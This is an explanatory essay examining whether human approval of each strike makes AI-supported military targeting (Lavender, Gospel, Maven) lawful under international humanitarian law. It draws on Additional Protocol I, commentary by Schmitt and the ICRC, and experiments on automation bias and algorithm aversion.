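# The claim that human approval of every strike makes AI-supported targeting legally unproblematic

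## The claim and how AI-supported targeting works

Several armed forces now use artificial intelligence to help decide what and whom to attack. Much of the software is an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), which is not itself a weapon but uses AI to filter information, make predictions or recommend actions, including targets, to a person who decides. Israel has used data tools to find targets in Gaza, and the United States has used AI in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. When critics ask whether such software leads to unlawful killing, officials and manufacturers tend to answer that it only advises and that a person approves each strike. They thereby suggest that, if a person approves, the software raises no problem under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, also called the law of war.

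### The claim in its speakers' words

On 3 April 2024, the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call reported that Israeli intelligence had used a system named Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. A day later, *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) quoted the reply that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had given the Guardian. The IDF denied using any AI that identifies terrorist operatives and described Lavender as "simply a database". It added, "Information systems are merely tools for analysts in the target identification process."

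The IDF (2024) published a fuller account on 18 June 2024, on a web page it last updated in October 2026. It described separate human decisions. An analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander approves the strike after hearing from other specialists. The account covers Lavender and Habsora ("the Gospel"), a tool that points analysts towards buildings and other objects. The army says neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

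American statements from 2026 are shorter and more sweeping. Within a week of the first strikes on Iran, US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the command's AI tools are there to help its specialists, whose work follows a strict process "aligned with US policy, military doctrine and the law" (republished in Jewish World Review). In a video released on 11 March, the head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). At a Senate hearing on 30 April, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about targeting that had destroyed schools and hospitals (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His reply on AI at that hearing was "We follow the law and humans make decisions"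 (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

British ministers have promised less than human approval of every strike. Answering a parliamentary question on 4 February 2026, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2026) wrote in *Defence* that any system supporting targeting requires "context-appropriate human involvement", and that nobody can delegate responsibility for the use of force to a machine. Such involvement need not mean approving every strike. The blog post *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) quotes a Financial Times report by Charles Clover, from about June, in which some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, meaning that armed forces use force only after a person gives the command, but then indicated that exceptional circumstances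 might justify letting machines decide.

Palantir makes the claim on its customers' behalf. The American company is behind the Maven Smart System, a platform that US forces use to find and manage targets. Louis Mosley, who runs its British and European business, told the BBC in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline, "There's always a human in the loop." He added, "That's the current set-up." The interviewer then asked about commanders short of time who might order their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's output. Mosley called that "a question for our military customers", indicating that Palantir does not control how they carry out the human approval it vouches for.

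### Three claims in one answer

These statements combine three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The factual claim is that a person approves each strike. The classification claim is that the system is therefore not an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. The legal claim is that using the system therefore raises no legal problem.

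Cooper, Hegseth, Mosley and the IDF all assert the factual claim outright, but only the IDF specifies that one person approves the target and another approves the strike. The assurances go further than some of the written rules. According to Defense One (2026), Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets. But under a 2023 Pentagon directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons need only be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Lyngaas points out that "appropriate" is open to interpretation. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump has since ordered an update of the military's AI policy.

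The classification claim also has many supporters. The IDF called it "completely false" that its tools autonomously select strike targets, and Mosley said nobody should see Maven as an automated targeting system. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, says in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026) that the critical distinction is between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the ...". The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it.

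Hardly anyone states the legal claim explicitly. Hegseth comes closest, but he asserts both lawfulness and human decision-making without saying that the first follows from the second. The IDF maintains that its strikes are lawful, but it bases this on more than human approval, citing a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians for every strike. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". That assigns responsibility for an unlawful strike without making the strike lawful. Because the legal claim is mostly implied, it is fair to treat it as an inference that the assurances encourage, though some of the speakers might reject it if asked directly.

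### One target, four phases

Whether a person's approval is enough to make AI-supported targeting legally unproblematic depends partly on how much happens before that person is asked. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), by two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several published military doctrines into a cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back. During this cycle, an AI-enabled decision support system (AI-DSS) can describe, by filtering and flagging information; predict, for instance where enemy troops will move; or prescribe, by recommending a course of action or nominating a target. Nomination is the step at which a person or a system proposes someone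 or something as a target.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* uses a fictional, simplified example to show where each piece of software fits in the targeting process. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, wrote the story to show how things go wrong, and it is not evidence of how often they do.

An army is watching a town across the border from which enemy forces have launched attacks. In the first phase, people decide what the campaign should achieve. Blanchard and Bruun think meaningful AI support for this phase is still more an aspiration than a reality, although wargaming software may shape goals indirectly.

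Most of the software in the story is used in the second phase. Algorithms scan satellite images for anomalies and over a month flag twelve sites, including a disused community centre. The army then tracks every phone that enters the centre. One phone arrives and sends a text message, which a program translates as containing the words "launching soon". The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man, Christo, and scores the likelihood that he belongs to the enemy force at seven out of ten. That is the threshold for classifying someone as a member, so the software has in effect nominated him.

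The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence behind the score: social media posts, calls and online contacts, and camera sightings near an enemy base. They skip some of it and confirm the rating. The unit's command quickly signs off on the resulting intelligence report and sends a surveillance drone. These steps approve the target, but not yet a strike.

The haste matters because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

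Someone must also work out how to attack. In the American process that Defense One outlines, a specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail, and planning staff turn the results into a war plan and then into orders for flying units. Software now assists with this work. Maven can suggest how much force to use, given the people and aircraft available. Rozouvan reports in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* that the Asgard network uses AI to identify and prioritise targets and then to suggest weapons for destroying them.

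In the third phase, the drone reaches the community centre. Its software recognises trucks and crates, and classifies four figures as military-aged males by their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the cargo probably relates to the recent attacks, and an urgent recommendation to strike before the convoy leaves goes up the chain of command. A human then decides whether to approve the strike. The IDF says that in its own procedure an operational commander makes this decision, rather than one of the intelligence officers who identified the target. In the fourth phase, after the attack, AI can help estimate the damage.

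People decide at several points in this story, so the factual claim that a human approves every strike could be true. But software picked out the building, supplied the translation, matched the phone to a name and scored the phone's owner before any commander looked at the case. Blanchard and Bruun make the general point that a system that prioritises targets influences which potential targets its users see at all.

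There is a serious case for working this way. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his forces had often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. Some of it might have shown that a building was full of civilians. Blanchard and Bruun note that some commentators expect AI to improve estimates of civilian harm in the second phase, for example by mapping critical infrastructure.

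### Where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, operates only in the third phase of the cycle, where it compares what its sensors detect with a target profile that people set beforehand and attacks when the two match. It need not contain any AI, and some analysts count landmines as autonomous weapons. People decide in advance which types of target the weapon will attack, but the weapon selects the particular person or object, whereas with an AI-DSS a person makes that decision.

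On Blanchard and Bruun's analysis, an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will therefore attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by an AI-DSS causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. This is the best reason to think that human approval matters, but approval is a safeguard only if the person can challenge, correct or reject the output.

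The same system can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on how its crew has set it, what their rules of engagement permit and who is in command. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American missile system. In manual mode, it detects and selects a target, and a human operator decides whether to engage it. In auto-fire mode, it engages the selected target by itself.

Newer targeting software also narrows the gap between AI-supported targeting and autonomous weapons. After talks with Palantir representatives in May 2026, Rozouvan reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that militaries can automate parts of the company's platform to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In one example from the company, the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer,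 and the pilot needs only to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Only the human command keeps this from being an autonomous weapon. Palantir's UK defence lead, Polly Scully, said that it is up to the military to decide how far to automate, within legal bounds.

The classification claim can therefore be true of a system at one time and false at another. It also settles less of the legal question than it may appear to. International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons, so a system that isn't classified as one avoids much of that scrutiny. But IHL still applies and, as Lyngaas notes, requires commanders to minimise civilian casualties as far as feasible whatever technology they use.

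### Anthropic's red line

The same boundary was central to a public dispute in February 2026. Anthropic, whose Claude language models helped to power Maven, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons and objected to their use for surveillance. The Pentagon announced that it would phase Claude out and later designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Claude stayed in use in the meantime. People familiar with US operations told Lyngaas that it had helped to sift data and flag potential targets for commanders in the Iran war. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision*, published by Senator Mark Kelly's office, reports that he pressed a Pentagon official on the contradiction.

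In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, grants that the company's refusal to supply unsupervised weapons may have ethical value. But she objects that the refusal seems to treat a human's authorisation as the main safeguard, when some systems reduce the human's part to a "nominal input". A company that rules out one use does not declare every other use safe. Ruling out only full autonomy still permits AI to nominate targets, though, and in Villar's view, authorisation alone does not show that anyone has judged whether those targets are lawful.

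## What the law of war asks of the person who approves a strike

Villar's objection raises the question of what a person is supposed to judge before authorising a strike. Most of the answer is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty sets conditions that an attack must meet and duties for the people who plan, order and carry it out, and nothing in it makes an attack lawful just because someone approved it.

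### The duties in Additional Protocol I

Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction, which requires armed forces always to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A disused community centre may therefore be a lawful target while fighters are loading rockets there, and stop being one once they have left for good.

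Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule in Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

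Article 57, on precautions in attack, bears most directly on approval. It requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose weapons and tactics to minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. The phrase plainly covers a commander who approves a strike, and probably also an intelligence officer who approves a target for others to strike. Their duties continue after approval. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

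A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several states have adopted the same reading for Additional Protocol I. The duty therefore grows with an army's means, so a headquarters with drones, analysts and an hour to spare has to check more than a platoon under fire.

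The law also judges people on what they could have known at the time, which lawyers call the reasonable-commander standard. In the *Galić* case (2003), judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An honest and reasonable mistake can be lawful even if civilians die. But a commander who does not look at relevant evidence may not have made reasonable use of the information available.

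The United States signed the protocol without ratifying it, and Israel never joined. Customary law still binds both, including its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, notes that both countries accept Article 52's definition of military objectives as customary law. He thinks the duty to take feasible steps to verify a target is customary too.

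Some of the law on who and what may be attacked is disputed. The United States counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically as military objectives, a reading that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rejects. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* long denied that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status. A revision in July 2023 told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an army may attack members of a non-state armed group at any time only if they have a continuous combat function, whereas the United States takes a broader view of membership. Software that scores people on whether they "belong" to a group may therefore not measure what makes someone a lawful target.

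In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court held that before attacking a civilian for taking part in hostilities, the army needs thoroughly verified information about that person's identity and activity.

### What software may inform and a person must decide

These duties fall on people, and the ICRC, a humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, bases its position on this. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that humans must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute. A commander can use a software estimate of how many people are in a building, but must still decide whether the expected deaths would be excessive. The ICRC uses the term "human rubber stamp" for a person who launches an attack based solely on the output of an AI decision support system.

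The ICRC does not object to AI decision-support systems as such. It accepts that careful use of them may allow quicker and fuller analysis, help commanders choose weapons that spare civilians, and improve compliance with the law. Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, take the same position in a 2024 post, writing that outputs "can inform but must not replace human judgement". They doubt that the context-dependent assessments the law requires can be turned into mathematical goals for a machine.

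SIPRI researchers Blanchard and Bruun report broad recognition that IHL allows people to use automated tools for parts of these judgements, but only up to a limit. States have not agreed where that limit lies. Blanchard and Bruun themselves worry about speed combined with automation bias. Faster recommendations lead to more attacks in quick succession and leave less time to find out whether civilians are present. At worst, the operator passively approves whatever the system recommends, and the AI-DSS becomes in effect an autonomous weapon.

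The qualifier "de facto" matters because a passive approver still gives the command, so the system is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Blanchard and Bruun's argument is better understood as a point about how the system works in practice: if the approver never rejects anything, mistakes pass through to the strike much as they would without an approver. This doesn't change which rules apply, but it weakens the assumption that the approver is applying them.

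Opacity, the user's inability to see why a system produced a given output, makes this harder to fix. Zhou and Greipl point out that users have more trouble spotting an error if they cannot understand how the system reached its output. The ICRC considers an autonomous weapon indiscriminate by nature, and wants it prohibited, if opacity prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining what it will do. It does not say the same of every opaque AI-DSS, which is sensible because a person can check a recommendation against other evidence before anyone acts on it.

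Commanders rely on informants whose reasoning they cannot fully inspect, so an AI system's opacity alone does not make relying on it unlawful. But an intelligence officer can question an informant, or ask a colleague why they trust the informant. An approver using an opaque system needs a substitute for those checks, such as test results from similar conditions or independent evidence about the target. Without one, there is little basis for calling the reliance reasonable.

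But independent evidence helps only if it bears on whether the target is lawful. Bruun and Bo, writing for the ICRC's law and policy blog in 2025, give the example of a system whose designers assume that using prepaid phone cards indicates enemy status. Migrant workers may use such cards too. An approver could confirm that a man uses prepaid cards and still not know whether he is a fighter, because the mistake is in the target profile (the traits the system looks for), not in the data about him.

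Bias can also hide civilians from the approver. In another of Bruun and Bo's examples, a system trained on too few images of people in wheelchairs fails to detect them near a target. The commander then judges proportionality using an estimate of civilian harm that is too low. Bruun and Bo, of SIPRI, argue that reducing such bias may be a legal obligation, because Article 57's duty of constant care extends to the whole civilian population. They want users of an AI-DSS to have several layers of verification.

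Villar goes further than either pair of SIPRI authors. She distinguishes software that displays information for people to assess from software that generates target profiles. The second kind, she argues, picks out correlated features and presents the operator with a target "ready for engagement", without the context that gave the data meaning. For instance, whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on what that person is doing at the time. This is a good objection to approving a profile alone, but it is less convincing against every system that nominates targets, because an approver with access to the underlying intelligence and time to read it can recover much of the context.

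### A score without the evidence behind it

In Airwars' story, software scores a man named Christo at seven out of ten. Suppose an officer must decide whether to approve him as a target. The officer sees his name, the score and the membership threshold it meets, but none of the messages, calls or camera sightings behind the score. With only this information, the officer can verify that the score meets the threshold, but not that the evidence supports the score.

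This check shows only that the system's output meets the army's own threshold. It doesn't establish whether the phone belongs to Christo, whether the translation of his message is right, or what he does for the enemy force, if anything. It is also unclear what "seven out of ten" means. If it were a well-calibrated probability, three in ten people with that score would not be members, but if it is just an index that the designers found useful, the proportion could be anything.

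Even a system with low error rates can wrongly flag many people. Suppose 30,000 people in a population of a million adults belong to an armed group, and a system flags 90% of them and only 1% of everyone else. It will flag 27,000 members and 9,700 other people, so more than a quarter of those it flags are not members. An officer who knows only that the system is "99% accurate on civilians" could easily miss this.

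IHL sets no numerical threshold for doubt, so no calculation can settle whether the officer may approve the target. But how the duty to verify applies is fairly clear. If the evidence is on another screen and there is time to look, checking it is feasible, and the officer must either do so or have good reason to believe that a competent colleague already has. If rockets are about to be launched and the officer has only seconds, less checking is feasible. Christo must still be presumed a civilian even if nobody had time to check, so the officer may have to rely on other evidence, such as seeing him operate a launcher.

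Commanders cannot personally read every intercept, and the law does not require them to. If an analyst has examined the messages and calls, the commander who approves the strike can reasonably rely on that work. In Airwars' story, the analyst skipped some of the evidence. The commander might still have acted honestly and reasonably, even though the army as a whole had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

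### The reply from Michael Schmitt

Schmitt defends this kind of division of labour in his analysis of Gospel and Lavender, and finds neither system inherently unlawful. He stresses that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses them and is assessing them in the abstract, from media reports, the IDF's explanations and his own experience of targeting.

Schmitt argues that modern armies collect so much intelligence that analysts overlook or misroute some of it, and people die as a result. Software that brings together everything known about a person or building can reduce such errors and leave analysts more time for assessment. It can also replace stale information faster than they can. Schmitt even thinks it arguable that failing to use these systems would, in certain circumstances, violate the duty to take feasible precautions. If he is right, removing the software and keeping the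 human could make an attack less lawful.

Schmitt calls criticism of the reported 20-second reviews of people marked by Lavender "somewhat isolated from the broader targeting context", because reviewing the output is only one step in a longer process. IHL sets no minimum review time. An analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but verifying someone who is suspected of taking part in hostilities and is not fighting at the moment takes far more effort. Schmitt judges the process by whether the attacker ends up with reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful.

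This is a strong reply to the claim that a short review is unlawful in itself, but a weaker defence of any particular strike, because it depends on what the other steps contain. A quick first review may do no harm if the intelligence officer who approves the target looks at the evidence again. If nobody does, choosing the bomb carefully cannot make up for a mistake about who the person is. Schmitt himself says that a balanced assessment must examine the later steps.

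On automation bias, Schmitt replies that people in combat often trust their own instincts more than a machine, and that operational commanders are particularly reluctant to hand over decisions. How people behave is an empirical question, and he supports his answer with professional experience rather than measurements. He does find reports of analysts accepting outputs without further assessment "especially troubling". So he and the ICRC disagree less about the law than about how much to trust an army's procedures.

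### Whether approval is necessary or sufficient

Human approval is not enough to make a strike lawful. An attack on people known to be civilians is plainly unlawful even if a commander approves it. A diligent approver can also authorize unlawful strikes by applying an unlawful policy, such as one that permits excessive civilian deaths for each low-ranking fighter. Zhou and Greipl note that an AI-DSS cannot correct such a policy and may simply carry it out faster and more widely. None of the writers discussed here, including Schmitt, argues that approval is enough.

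It is harder to say whether the law of war requires a person to approve every strike. The United States holds that it does not. According to its *Law of War Manual*, the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not weapons, and the law of war does not specifically prohibit using autonomy to help operate weapons. A commander might therefore comply by making the legal judgement before activating a weapon, provided that judgement remained valid until the weapon struck.

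Even the ICRC's position allows some attacks that nobody individually approves. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons aimed at objects, not ban them all, and it acknowledges that warships already carry systems that engage incoming missiles without further human input. It does want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but it is asking states to adopt that ban as a new rule. Villar would require more where a person's status is ambiguous, because a judgement made in advance can't take account of what that person is doing at the time.

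The law requires someone to judge whether an attack is lawful, and to have enough information to do so. On the better reading, then, approval of each strike is neither sufficient nor always necessary. For a target such as Christo, a person will usually need to examine the individual case shortly before the strike, and an approval step is a natural place to do that.

### Who is responsible when approval fails

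As Schmitt reminds Israel, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. It cannot avoid that responsibility by blaming the software or a careless officer.

Individual criminal liability is narrower than the duty to verify. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to direct attacks intentionally against civilians. An approver who carelessly believed a false recommendation did not intend to attack civilians. The *Galić* judges accepted that recklessness, but not negligence, could be enough under the law they applied. Commanders can also be liable if they failed to act when they knew, or had reason to know, that subordinates were committing crimes. A strike approved without proper scrutiny might therefore breach the duty to verify even if no one committed a war crime.

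AI can widen the gap by obscuring who knew what. Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands problem", in which designers, developers and users all contribute to a system's behaviour. An early output from an AI-DSS may also shape several later decisions in the targeting process, making it hard for investigators to reconstruct why the army chose a target. The operator who is held responsible may have had the least opportunity to discover the error.

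Legal review before use could catch some of these problems. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC argues that this duty covers an AI-DSS that is part of a weapon system or part of the process in which armed forces expect to use a weapon system. It also argues that reviewers must consider automation bias as well as the software. For other systems that inform decisions to use force, it recommends review at least as a matter of good practice. Blanchard and Bruun consider the scope of the duty less clear, especially for separate software components, and say that states have yet to address it systematically.

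### Proposed rules

The ICRC attached 16 preliminary recommendations on AI-DSS to its 2025 submission. Several would change what an approver sees and does:

- Developers should design interfaces that let users challenge outputs and understand how inputs led to them.
- Users must not treat an output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and need to cross-check it against all other reasonably available intelligence.
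- Armed forces should consider deliberately slowing down parts of the process, which the ICRC calls "tactical patience".
- After an operation, users should examine how people responded to the system, and suspend it if they find problems affecting reliability, compliance or safety.

These are recommendations to states, though the ICRC presents some of them as applications of existing law. They also include the limit that an AI-DSS must not feed target profiles directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

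No international forum is dedicated to AI-DSS. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options. States could add AI-DSS to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, which would draw on a decade of expertise but might cover only the systems most like such weapons. They could start a separate process, which would take time and might produce contradictory rules. Or they could take no specific approach and hope that general work on military AI helps, although its results would probably lack detail. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider the second option.

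The existing talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a report that includes a requirement for control and human judgement. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted states to choose their own forms of human control.

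The review conference ended on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations.

Even a binding agreement might not apply to systems whose targets a person approves. The expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those steps. Approving the particular target or strike appears to count as intervention, but setting the target's parameters beforehand does not. Delegations changed the draft before adopting it, so the final wording may differ. If it keeps this test, states would still have to decide whether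 a person who approves every target the system proposes has intervened.

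## What experiments show about people who check machine advice

Whether approving every proposed target counts as real human intervention depends partly on how often the person notices the machine's errors. Michael Schmitt expects people in combat to trust their own instincts over a machine's output, while the SIPRI researchers fear that operators will approve its recommendations with little scrutiny. Psychologists have tested versions of both ideas since the 1990s, and both sides can find support in the results.

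### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

As computers took over more of the work of flying, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied whether people would stop checking their instruments. They found that automation bias can produce two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. In targeting, an example would be approving a strike on a civilian whom software has wrongly nominated as a target. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when someone overlooks a family in a building because the software detected nobody there.

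In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka described an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to track a moving circle with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid made mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions.

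Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six. The students thought the aid less reliable than it was, so blind faith doesn't explain these errors. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors.

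Even so, the aided students did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. Schmitt defends targeting software on the same grounds, arguing that a fallible tool can still reduce the total number of mistakes. But the students benefited from the aid when it was right, whereas an approver is there to catch the cases where the machine is wrong.

Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that holding pilots accountable did not significantly improve their performance, although pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence that was never there. Someone who approved a strike could therefore give investigators an honest but false account of what they had checked.

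### Aircraft and simulated drone strikes

Two more recent experiments come closer to targeting. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing and tail shape. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

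Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Switching was sometimes correct, so these figures measure reliance on advice rather than error.

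Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw a series of eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked as containing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said what it had contained, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could be wrong, but not that its advice was random.

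When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. They gave some weight to the stakes, since they were less willing to abandon a judgement that the target was civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy.

These participants could check the robot only against a fading memory, and they never learned whether an answer had been right. In that position, it is reasonable to defer to an adviser who seems more competent. The experiment is therefore a fair model of an officer who sees only a name and a score, but a poor model of one who has the intelligence file and time to read it.

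Both experiments were easier than reviewing nominations in one respect, because participants committed to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas someone reviewing a nomination starts with the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation. A measure of this type reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals.

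### Soldiers who distrust the machine

People can also reject good advice. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people prefer their own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. It is prominent in the newer experiments with military participants.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The analysis covered only cases where an AI had contradicted a participant's first answer in the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer by looking closely. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these cases and civilians in 9.0%, including cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for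 differences such as age, AI background and performance in practice.

The cadets had no such advantage when the AI was right. They stuck to a wrong answer despite correct advice in 44.4% of all the cases, compared with 45.1% for the civilians. Some may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of AI. A reviewer who ignores correct advice can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that output.

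The most direct challenge to fears of rubber-stamping comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause high collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

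This is good evidence against assuming that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. A reviewer can approve fewer of a system's targets without being any better at telling correct targets from mistaken ones, and participants may have trusted the human officers too much.

Other studies of military decisions suggest the same but rely on self-reports. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers, participants often questioned a robot's grasp of morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior American officers and found that they trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes and left humans some control. The students in Skitka's simulator also knew that their aid was fallible but still followed it.

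### Training, explanations and time pressure

In a second simulator experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce either error. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students in training that they must verify the aid's output. Students taught specifically about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

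The West Point results fit the idea that training helps people handle wrong advice, but do not prove it. The army both selects and trains its cadets, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, before AI tools became so common. Kahn and colleagues also could not measure omission errors, which training had failed to reduce in the simulator.

Explanations have a more ambiguous effect. In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between AI and human sources, and the researchers say it encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. That is an improvement if the recommendations are sound, but an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of interface design, found that visual explanations made users think a system was more reliable, while text explanations did not consistently raise their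 ratings of its accuracy. Neither result shows whether users caught more errors. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify outputs independently, and that simplistic or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

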